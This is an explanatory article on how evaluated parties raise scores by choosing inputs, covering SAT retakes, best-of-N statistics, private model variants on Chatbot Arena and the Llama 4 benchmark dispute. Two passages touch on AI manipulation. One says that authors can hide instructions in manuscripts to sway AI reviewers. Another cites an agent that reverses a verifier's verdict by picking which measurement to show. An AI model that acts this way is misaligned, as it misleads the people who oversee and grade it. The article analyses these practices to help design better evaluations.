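# How evaluated parties manipulate automated evaluators by choosing the inputs, and how to prevent it

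## What it means for the evaluated party to choose the inputs

An evaluation turns information about a person, an organisation or an AI system (the evaluated party) into a score or a verdict. Universities evaluate applicants, auditors evaluate companies, and AI developers evaluate their models, and software increasingly does the grading. The evaluator is the rule, program, model or person that produces the score, and an input is anything that reaches the evaluator and can change its verdict. In many evaluations, the evaluated party chooses some of the inputs, for example by deciding which version to submit, which tests to report or which evidence to show. Input selection means choosing which true inputs reach the evaluator. The evaluated party can use it to raise its score without lying or tampering with the evaluator.

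The SAT, an admission test that many American universities use, is a simple example. Total scores run from 400 to 1600. *Understanding Scores* (2024), a brochure from the test's publisher, College Board, puts the likely variation at about 40 points either way if a student took the test again under identical conditions. Suppose a student whose ability corresponds to 1200 takes the test five times, scores 1150, 1190, 1250, 1180 and 1230 (an average of 1200), and sends the 1250. Another student, whose ability corresponds to 1220, takes it once and sends a score of 1220. An admissions office that ranks by score will wrongly place the first student above the second, even though both scores are genuine.

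College Board's *Score Choice* describes a policy that allows students to choose which scores to send by test date, and universities receive only those scores. Some universities have their own rules on which scores they want, but it is up to the student to follow them.

The 40 points are a standard deviation, the usual measure of noise. To calculate it from a handful of scores, we square each score's distance from the average, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. For the five scores above, this gives √(6400/4) = 40. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single score, so averaging five sittings reduces the noise to about 18 points. Reporting only the highest score loses this reduction and selects the luckiest result.

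### The five inputs

One can write any evaluator as a function of five inputs:

verdict = f(version, items, conditions, evidence, account)

The version is what gets scored, such as a sitting of a test, a draft or a trained model. AI developers often score several variants of a model privately before they pick one to publish, as Meta did before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested before publishing a score, or how closely the variants' results are correlated.

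Items are the questions or tasks. In AI they mostly come from a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares a benchmark to a standardized test. A party that did not write the tasks may still influence which of them count. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. There is no sign that OpenAI dropped the other 23 for being hard, but leaving out hard problems can raise a score. For example, a model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%, but it would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

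Conditions cover how the test runs, such as time limits, equipment, prompt wording and the computing budget. They matter most for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent is a model plus the software around it (the scaffold, or harness), which supplies the tools, keeps track of information and retries failed steps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The computing budget can matter even more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%.

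Evidence is what the evaluator sees of the work. For an agent, the fullest evidence is the trajectory, the complete record of what the agent saw, did and wrote during the task. An evaluator may get much less, perhaps only the final files or a few test results. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) found that an agent can reverse a verdict by picking which permitted measurement to show.

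The account is the party's own description of its work, such as a cover letter, an abstract or an agent's closing summary. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) mention job applicants who describe their accomplishments in terms that a screening algorithm is likely to favour. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the work of people or other AI systems. Accounts especially influence this kind of judge because it receives both the description and the work as text.

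Whether a party can exploit an input depends on who picks it, whether the picker knows the result when picking it, and whether the picker can take it back. The table lists these facts for the student with five sittings. Another evaluation can use the same rows and last three columns with its own answers.

| Input | In the SAT case | Who picks it? | Have they seen the result when they pick? | Can they withdraw it? |
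|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version submitted | The sitting that counts | The student | Yes | Yes, by not sending it |
| Test items | The questions | The test's publisher | No | No |
| Test conditions | Format and time limits | The test's publisher | No | No |
| Evidence shown | The record of the other sittings | The student | Yes | Yes, by not sending it |
| Party's own account | The application essay | The student | No, the reader judges it later | No |

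An input is open to selection if the evaluated party picks it and at least one of the last two answers is yes. Here, the version and the evidence are open to selection. "Seen the result" also covers learning most of it privately before the official test, which a developer can do with a copy of the benchmark and an author can do with access to the same AI reviewer that a conference uses.

### Scores, ratings and errors

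How far a party can move a verdict by choosing the inputs depends partly on how noisy the evaluator is. Benchmark scores have sampling noise because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is roughly √(p(1−p)/n). GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, has 198 questions, so a model that gets 77% right has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Epoch AI ran one model on this test with different prompts and degrees of randomness in the model's answers, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, but a party free to choose which setting to report could have reported 80%.

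A leaderboard ranks many systems by their scores, usually in public. Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns votes of this kind into ratings. It gives each system a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

and a computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale:

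E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Here E is player i's expected score against player j. After each game the rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the constant K scales the change. A player rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 64%. Both methods assume that one number per player is enough to predict every match. That assumption fails when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. In that case, a party that picks its opponents can gain rating points without getting any better.

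Evaluators that return a verdict instead of a number can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, the evaluator accepts a false claim or passes work that should fail. In a false negative, it rejects something that should pass. Since the evaluated party normally wants to pass, the inputs it chooses normally add false positives.

### Selection, fabrication and injected instructions

Selection differs from fabrication in that every submitted input can be true. Someone who checked every score in the SAT case would find nothing wrong. In one of the hiring scenarios that Laufer and colleagues describe, by contrast, a weak candidate passes after lying about her experience, and a call to her former employer would expose the lie. A similar check would not expose selection, because the problem lies in the inputs that were never submitted.

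Training on the test differs from choosing the inputs because it changes the evaluated party and leaves the inputs the same. OpenAI uses "contamination" for cases where the tasks, the answers or close variants appear in a model's training data, or where the model can find them during the test, for example by browsing. The score then overstates how well the model would do on new tasks. The usual remedy is to use private or newly written tasks, but this doesn't prevent a developer from scoring twenty versions of a model on the private tasks and publishing only the best result.

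Unlike older grading programs, an LLM judge may follow instructions that it finds in the material it is grading. For example, an author can hide a line in a manuscript that tells an AI reviewer to recommend acceptance. This is an attack on the evaluator, and the defence is to make the judge treat everything in the submission as material to grade. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) groups hidden instructions with choices of presentation and framing under "evaluation manipulation", a term that covers any attempt to shift the evaluator's judgment without a matching improvement in the scientific evidence.

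That definition of the harm is sensible, but it combines things that need different remedies. An author might write ten honest abstracts, run each past an AI reviewer and submit the one with the highest score. A filter for hidden text would find nothing, because the author has given the reviewer no instructions and has only selected among accounts of their own work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also notes that clearer writing or a corrected analysis can improve both the paper and its review, so not every revision is suspect. One way to find the boundary between acceptable and suspect revisions is to hold methods, data and results fixed, change only the presentation, and see whether the review changes.

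### What the evaluation is for

Whether selection does any harm depends on what people use the verdict for. The 1250 does no harm to a university that wants to know how well an applicant does on their best day. Laufer and colleagues give a general framework for this question. Most earlier models of strategic behaviour have two players, a subject who wants to pass and an evaluator who wants to measure accurately. Laufer and colleagues add a third player, society, which wants to find people with some property and delegates the testing to an evaluator that may have its own aims.

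Each possible description of a subject is a state, detailed enough to cover the subject's abilities, how the subject came by them and the circumstances of the test. Four sets of states matter:

- Iₛ, the states that society wants to identify;
- Iₑ, the states that the evaluator wants to identify;
- P, the states that pass the test;
- R, the states that the subject can reach with a limited budget of effort.

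A subject can pass if at least one state is in both R and P. Each state is either in or out of each of the four sets, which gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of situation. In a good evaluation, likely states pass if and only if they are in Iₛ.

Laufer and colleagues trace evaluation failures to three gaps: between a subject's performance and underlying ability, between the evaluator's aim and what the test measures, and between the evaluator's aim and society's. Taking a test repeatedly exploits the first gap. If a university admits everyone who scores 1240 or more, a student who reaches that score only by taking the test five times gets in without the underlying ability, having spent effort on extra attempts instead of on learning.

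The third player matters because an input can be unsafe even when the evaluator picks it. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, for example, a good deal of money and technology went into a springy track that would help runners break records. Event organisers like records too, so the people who set the test conditions had reason to want high scores. The sport's governing body limited how springy the track could be. The incentives are similar in grade inflation, where students want high marks and universities gain from satisfied alumni and employable graduates.

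Under the framework, a subject who games a test is not always at fault. Laufer and colleagues imagine a law firm that uses golf to find applicants from privileged families. A capable student from a poorer background takes golf lessons to pass this test and gets the job, which leaves society better off.

Because a state is either in a set or out of it, the framework can show where an evaluation goes wrong but not by how much. A designer needs to quantify the error to decide whether five attempts are tolerable.

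### Input independence

An evaluation has input independence when the evaluated party does not choose what reaches the evaluator based on the verdict it will produce. The party's choice does damage only if it can both control the input and tell what verdict will follow. An evaluation can separate this control from this knowledge in three ways.

One defense is to fix the inputs before anyone knows the results. Alongside Score Choice, the SAT lets students send their scores to up to four recipients for free. According to College Board, students must name these recipients during the test or within three days of it, before scores come out, so they commit to sending whatever score they get. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers (programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task), applies the same principle to evidence. Its instructions list in advance what the verifier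 will see, and every check must be based on that list. This defense is weaker when the evaluated party can practice on a copy of the test, because even an early choice may then be informed.

A disinterested party or a random draw can choose the inputs instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) formalizes this approach. A verifier questions a language model whose internal state it cannot see. The verifier draws each challenge from a probability distribution that depends on the dialogue so far, what the verifier knew at the outset, and a private record that the model never sees. The questions can change during the review, but the criterion for acceptance stays fixed. A random draw also removes the need to ask what the chooser stands to gain.

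The remaining way is to admit every input that exists. A university that required all SAT scores and averaged them would compare 1200 with 1220 and rank the two students correctly. Public reporting of AI scores tends to do the opposite. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) simulates the market for AI evaluations and models a published score as a running maximum, max(previous published score, new measurement), so a lucky measurement can raise the score permanently and no later measurement can lower it. This is a modelling assumption, though it matches how the student in the SAT case behaves. Admitting every input is difficult because the evaluator has to know what exists, and only the developer knows how many variants of a model it has scored in private.

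Input independence is different from the evaluator's organisational independence, which concerns who owns it, who pays it and where its staff come from. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors of AI companies to disclose financial ties, for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. An auditor could satisfy all of these demands and still see only what the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. They therefore also want auditors to define the metrics instead of validating an approach that the company has preselected, which is a demand for input independence.

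Conversely, a developer that runs a fixed public test on its own model has almost no organisational independence, but it did not pick the questions and cannot change the answer key. Epoch AI compared the accuracy that developers reported on GPQA for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own standardised runs, and found that most of the reported scores aligned closely. Self-reporting has therefore mostly produced accurate numbers, at least for this test. However, the comparison covers only released models, and a developer could report an accurate score for one of these after testing any number of unreleased variants that scored lower.

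## How much choosing the best of several attempts raises a score

The student in the SAT example gained 50 points by sending the best of five scores, which is close to the expected gain of about 47 for five attempts with a standard deviation of 40 points. Best-of-N selection means making N attempts or versions, scoring all of them and reporting only the highest. The expected gain depends on the number of attempts and how widely their scores vary, so an evaluator can calculate it before deciding how many attempts to allow.

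### The expected maximum

Suppose that N attempts are equally good. Each has the same true level μ, and each score is μ plus independent noise that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s. For two attempts with scores a and b, the higher score is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

If two attempts receive independent scores a and b from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the higher score equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected value of μ. The difference a − b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2·s, so its expected absolute value is √(2/π) · √2·s = 2s/√π. Reporting the better of two attempts therefore raises the expected score by half of that, s/√π, or about 0.56s.

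The highest of N scores lies below a value x only if all N scores do. If each score has a probability F(x) of lying below x, the highest has a probability F(x)^N. A computer can then calculate the expected maximum as μ + c·s, where the multiplier c depends only on N.

| Attempts (N) | Expected gain | Gain if s = 3 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 3.5 |
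| 10 | 1.54s | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87s | 5.6 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 9.7 |

Noise in GPQA-Diamond scores has a standard deviation of roughly three percentage points. If a developer runs ten equally good models on such a test and publishes only the highest score, that score will be almost 5 points too high on average.

The gain grows slowly with N because very lucky scores are rare. The highest of N scores tends to fall near the level that one score in N exceeds. If scores are normally distributed, one in 10 lies more than 1.28s above the average, one in 100 more than 2.33s, and one in 1,000 more than 3.09s. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds less than the one before. The common approximation s√(2 ln N) is an upper limit on the gain, and at N = 50 it gives 2.80s when the true figure is 2.25s.

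A test designer can halve the expected gain by halving the noise, whereas cutting the number of attempts from 50 to 25 lowers it by only about an eighth. Most of the gain comes from the early attempts, and the second alone produces a quarter of the gain expected from fifty.

If the evaluator knows the number of attempts, N, it can subtract the expected gain from the best score. The best of ten normally distributed scores has a standard deviation of 0.59s, where s is the standard deviation of a single score, so a selected result can sometimes be more informative than a random one. When attempts are private, the evaluator usually doesn't know N, though Yang and Chen study how to estimate the selection that might be behind a published lead.

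### Correlated attempts and occasional jackpots

Attempts are often less independent than the calculation assumes. Ten variants of one model that take the same benchmark face the same questions, and if those questions happen to suit the model family, all ten scores will be too high together. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) gives the adjustment for estimates that all have the same correlation ρ with one another. When ρ is zero or positive, one can write each score as

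score = true level + √ρ·s·(shared noise) + √(1−ρ)·s·(individual noise)

where both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on which attempt comes out on top, and it averages zero. Only the individual part contributes to the gain, which becomes c·s·√(1−ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, best-of-ten selection gains 0.77s instead of 1.54s. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves 71% of the gain, so moderate correlation is weak protection.

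The bell curve is also an assumption. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) derives the largest possible gain for noise of any shape that averages zero and is not negatively correlated between any two attempts. If every attempt has the same standard deviation, s, the limit for N attempts is (N − 1)s/√N, which is 2.8s for ten attempts and 6.9s for fifty. Noise that reaches this limit resembles a lottery in which exactly one attempt in each batch receives a large boost.

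Few evaluators are that extreme, but an LLM judge that occasionally gives full marks to a mediocre answer is somewhat similar. For such a judge, the table above can understate the gain from many attempts. Before relying on figures that assume a normal distribution, it is worth scoring the same piece of work a few hundred times and checking the highest scores as well as the standard deviation.

### Luck and real improvement

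So far the attempts have been equally good, which means that the whole gain is luck. In practice, variants differ. Suppose that their true levels also follow a normal distribution, with average μ and standard deviation t. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the expected top score is

μ + c·√(s² + t²)

The winner's lead over the average variant comes partly from real superiority and partly from lucky noise, in proportion to their variances, t² and s². Real superiority contributes c·t²/√(s² + t²), and noise contributes c·s²/√(s² + t²).

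For example, if a benchmark has noise of 3 points and the true levels of ten variants also vary by 3 points, the top score will be about 6.5 points above the average variant's true level. About 3.3 points of that lead are real and 3.3 are luck. With ten equal variants, the lead was 4.6 points, all of it luck. Real differences between variants therefore raise the published score but reduce the part due to luck, because the winning variant often wins by being better.

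Testing the winner again on fresh questions separates the lucky part of its gain from the real part, because on average only the real part remains. A customer who wants to know how good the released model is has no reason to object to the real part, but someone using the ranking to compare two developers' methods does if one developer submitted the best of 27 variants and the other had a single try.

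The top score on any noisy leaderboard is probably somewhat too high, even if nobody tests anything in private. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting a leaderboard selects favourable noise along with ability, even when the organiser fixes the pool of models in advance and evaluates each of them once on unseen tasks. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder tended to be the company that had most overestimated the oil. Private selection inflates scores further, especially for those who can make more attempts.

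### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million head-to-head votes ("battles") covering 243 models from 42 providers. The team included researchers from Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site and therefore an interest in how the leaderboard treats smaller competitors.

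The site's public data left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had trained them and matched the answers to companies. These answers can be wrong (some of the site's own experimental systems claimed to be ChatGPT), and 14 models gave no usable answer. The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, compared with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision models. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. After these tests, Meta published one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

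Nobody outside Meta and the Arena could see how the 27 variants had scored, so Singh and colleagues submitted models of their own in March 2025 to find out how much private testing can raise a score. They entered one checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names, without telling the site. One copy scored 1052, with a margin of error of ±21/22, and the other scored 1069 (±19/23), with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1059 (±18/23) and 1097 (±29/25), with nine models between them.

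We can use the best-of-N formula to check whether these gaps are surprising. When two models are evenly matched, a rating based on n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard deviation, so margins of about 21 points correspond to roughly 1,000 votes.

With noise of 11 points, two copies of the same model should score about 12 points apart on average, so the observed gap of 17 points is ordinary. Someone who always published the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points per release without improving the model. The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about 2.2 times the standard deviation expected for the difference between equal models, so it probably reflects some real difference in quality as well as noise.

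The paper also simulates larger numbers of variants. In the second version, the summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text and the appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. These figures conflict, because testing more variants cannot yield a smaller gain under the same assumptions. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier simulation that the Arena's operators had criticised, and the 50-point figure is the one to use.

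Unlimited private testing also contributes to a second problem, separate from selection. Developers receive conversations from their models' battles, so testing more private variants gives them more data to train on. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automatic benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

### The Arena's reply

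The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025). They put the lower score of the two identical checkpoints at 1054 and replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise and gives no evidence that the rankings would differ. This is correct about the two scores, but it does not answer the complaint about selection. Publishing the best of N scores raises the average published score even when each score is a fair measurement and the scores differ only by noise.

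The operators mainly disputed the size of the effect. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary variance, when it should have simulated votes and fitted ratings to them. The operators ran their own simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A model with an 11-point advantage would win 51.6% of battles instead of half.

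They also argued that the gain fades, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release and these votes don't depend on the luck that got the model chosen. If a rating combines n votes from before the choice with m votes from after it, the part due to luck shrinks to about n/(n + m) of its original size. A gain of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points if 2,000 more votes followed, or to 2.5 points if 10,000 did. Leaving out the votes from before the choice would remove the gain immediately.

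LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a model that really is better, and that benchmarks should help developers find their best model. According to the technical note, the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error in their ratings.

In their reply, the operators also denied favouring large companies. They wrote that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They added that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in early 2025, two to three times as many as labs like xAI and OpenAI. But they promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear to everyone.

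They put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%. The paper had counted only 8.8% as open source because it left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public. They noted that the training result came from an LLM judge on a fixed set of 500 questions, so it is weak evidence of how people would vote. They also confirmed that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

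### How far apart the two sides are

Dividing each claimed gain by the multiplier for its number of attempts gives the spread of scores that the claim implies. For the Arena's figure, this is 11/2.25, or about 5 points. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Attempts | Gain (points) | Implied spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operators' simulation of identical variants, 3,000 votes | 50 | 11 | 5 |
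| Vote noise from the formula, 3,000 votes | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| Vote noise from the formula, 1,000 votes | 50 | 25 | 11 |
| Resampling of 4,676 matches | 27 | 32 to 56 | 16 to 28 |
| Critics' simulation, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Critics' simulation, summary of findings | 10 | 100 | 65 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and the leaderboard's operators nearly agree on how much choosing the best of several identical variants raises a score. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, but it uses the approximation s√(2 ln N). The exact multiplier reduces the gain to 14 points, and the operators' figure is 11.

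The resampling figures come from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which multiplies the expected maximum by the spread of scores, as in the formula above. Repeatedly resampling 4,676 Arena matches produced gains of 56, 45 or 32 points for 27 variants, depending on how the evaluation pipeline was set up. With so few matches, each model presumably has far fewer votes than the 3,464 a typical model has at launch on the live site, so these gains are probably too large for the live leaderboard. They are more relevant to people who run small leaderboards.

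The 50-point estimate is larger mainly because it assumes that the variants differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues consider more realistic. In their example, true quality varies by 20 points. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, by the exact formula, the winner scores 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points come from better quality and only 4 from luck.

The paper treats the entire rise as selection bias and notes that most of it would remain however many votes came in. The operators treat only the part due to luck as bias. For a user choosing a model, the operators have the better argument, because the 43 points describe a model that people do prefer. This holds only if the released model is the one that won and the user cares what Arena voters like. For someone comparing developers, the paper's criticism has merit, because a company with 50 private tests can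 beat one with better models and a single test.

The total gain depends on how much the variants that companies submit differ, which neither side measured. Only the Arena and the companies have the private scores needed to measure it.

The operators' assumption of 3,000 votes is also favourable. Under the site's policy, a rating can count as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, although the site usually collects more. At 1,000 votes, the gain from luck with 50 identical variants would be 25 points, which is more than the gap between the two Aya-Vision-8B copies that had four models ranked between them.

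### The Arena's policy since the dispute

The critics had asked for two changes that directly affect selection. According to Cohere's summary, providers should not be able to withdraw a model's score after submitting it, and each provider should have a strict limit, for example three, on the number of private variants it can test at once. With three variants and 1,000 votes each, luck would add about 9 points to the best variant's score. This limit would not cap the total number of variants, however, because a provider could test three this month and three more the next.

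The site adopted neither change for unreleased models and relied on fresh votes instead. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. That threshold was lenient, because the best of 10 identical variants gains about 10 points at 3,000 votes. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* had no such threshold. Under that policy, LMArena marked the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes had arrived.

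Arena's policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, keeps this rule and adds several others. A model can now appear on the leaderboard before its general release if the provider publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks of the score. In that case, the provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can evaluate it again. The provider must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

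For models that are already public, the 2026 policy rules out stopping a test once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. This fixes the input before the result is known, as when a student names the recipients of an SAT score on test day. But providers may still test several variants of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. In the terms of the earlier table, the version is still open to selection, and the fresh votes are meant to correct the score afterwards.

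Arena's policy may not fully correct the inflated score, because it gives no number for "enough" votes and does not specify whether the earlier votes stay in the rating. If they do, the rating still includes some of the luck in those votes. The requirement for written confirmation covers only models that enter the leaderboard before their public release, and it relies on the provider's word unless Arena discovers a difference.

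### Llama 4 and a different version for each benchmark

The requirement that the tested and released models be identical addresses a problem that became public with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised a high Arena score for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, but the score came from a version optimised for chat and labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (2025), the label was correct and the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but nothing told readers that the freely available model would perform differently. When the press asked about this, Meta said that it experimented with many versions.

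The Arena then changed its rules and tested the version that people could download. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* (2025) reports that the downloadable version ranked behind older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New votes on the experimental version could not have revealed this, because the public received a different model. The experimental version's high score was probably mostly accurate for that version.

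Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and attributed the uneven quality that users reported to implementations that still needed fixing (VentureBeat, *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, 2025). The denial may well be true, but it addresses only contamination, not the choice of versions.

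Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, later described how the company had made that choice. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a Financial Times interview by Melissa Heikkilä that Ars Technica republished in January 2026, he admits that the "results were fudged a little bit". Heikkilä paraphrases him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was senior enough to know, and the Arena episode fits his account. But Llama was developed by a unit separate from the research lab he had built up, and he was leaving Meta after disagreements about its direction. The interview does not identify the benchmarks or the versions, so the Arena score is still the only instance outsiders can check.

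A worked example shows why this practice is more effective than choosing one best model. Suppose that a developer has ten checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70% on each of three benchmarks, and that each measurement has noise of about 3 points. The scores might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Maths | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 68 | 70 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 66 | 73 | 69 | 69.3 |
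| 3 | 70 | 71 | 65 | 68.7 |
| 4 | **75** | 67 | 71 | 71.0 |
| 5 | 68 | 70 | **76** | 71.3 |
| 6 | 72 | 66 | 70 | 69.3 |
| 7 | 69 | **74** | 67 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 67 | 69 | 72 | 69.3 |
| 9 | 73 | 70 | 68 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 69 | 72 | 72 | 71.0 |

Taking the best score in each column gives 75 in maths, 74 in coding and 76 in science, an average of 75. Each is a real score, but no single checkpoint achieved all three. The checkpoint with the highest average, number 5, reaches 71.3. A customer who downloads any of the ten gets a model with a true accuracy of 70% on each of the three tests.

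If ten checkpoints are equally good and the noise is independent, the chance that the same one would score highest on all three benchmarks is 10 × (1/10)³, or 1 in 100. With five benchmarks, it is 1 in 10,000. However, readers who see only the published row cannot tell that it combines scores from three models.

If a developer must take all its scores from one checkpoint, averaging over more benchmarks reduces the gain from choosing the best one. The average over K benchmarks has a standard deviation of s/√K, so the choice gains c·s/√K. If the developer can choose a different checkpoint for each benchmark, the average gains the full c·s. With ten checkpoints and ten benchmarks with noise of 3 points, the expected gain is 1.5 points if all scores must come from one checkpoint and 4.6 points if they can come from different ones. In this example, requiring every score in a release to come from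 one identifiable version, which customers also receive, would remove about two thirds of the gain from luck, even if the developer never disclosed how many versions it had tried.

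## How to judge results that someone chose to show

A customer comparing AI models usually cannot make developers test a single version or publish every result, so the customer has to draw conclusions from results the developers picked. Readers of journal articles and job applicants' portfolios are in the same position. Withholding means leaving out an existing input because it would lower the score. An evaluator who expects withholding can often correct for much of its effect, and sometimes all of it.

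### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that withholding information should fail completely when the other side reasons carefully. Suppose five developers have privately run the same benchmark and scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A customer knows the scores but not which developer got which. Each developer can stay silent or publish its score, which the customer can verify, and each wants the customer to rate its model as highly as possible.

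If all five developers stay silent, the customer's best estimate for each is the average, 70. The developers with 80 and 90 can raise that estimate by publishing. Once they do, the three still silent average 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 55, so the developer with 60 also has a reason to publish. Only the developer with 50 is still silent, and the customer can deduce its score from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

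A party that holds several results is also under pressure to disclose them all. If a university knows that a student took the SAT five times but receives only one score, it can assume the worst about the other four, so the student is better off sending them all. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, note that a party free to submit any number of results in effect discloses everything it has.

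The argument holds only if the customer knows that each developer has a score, can verify it and bothers to draw the inference. Publishing must also be free. If it costs the equivalent of 8 points, a developer who scored 60 will stay silent, because publishing would raise the customer's estimate by only 5 points, from 55 to 60. The customer then can't tell whether a silent developer scored 50 or 60. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* lists such costs as an obstacle, along with doubt about whether the party has any information to disclose. For evaluations, this doubt is usually the bigger problem, because publishing a score costs little and a private test leaves few traces.

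### When the evaluator cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

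Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100 and every score is equally likely. Of 120 developers, 90 have run the test and 30 have not, and those 30 cannot prove that they have no result. The customer knows these numbers but not which developers have run the test.

The cut-off here is a score of 33⅓. The 60 developers with higher scores publish. The 30 with lower scores, which average 16.7, stay silent, as do the 30 without a result, whose models would average 50. The customer therefore estimates a silent developer's score at (30 × 16.7 + 30 × 50)/60, or 33.3. A developer with a score of 34 does slightly better by publishing, and one with a score of 32 by staying silent, so nobody has a reason to change.

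In general, let p be the share of developers that have a result and t the cut-off as a fraction of the scale. A developer exactly at the cut-off must get the same estimate either way:

t = [(1 − p)·½ + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

The right-hand side is the average quality of everyone who stays silent. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

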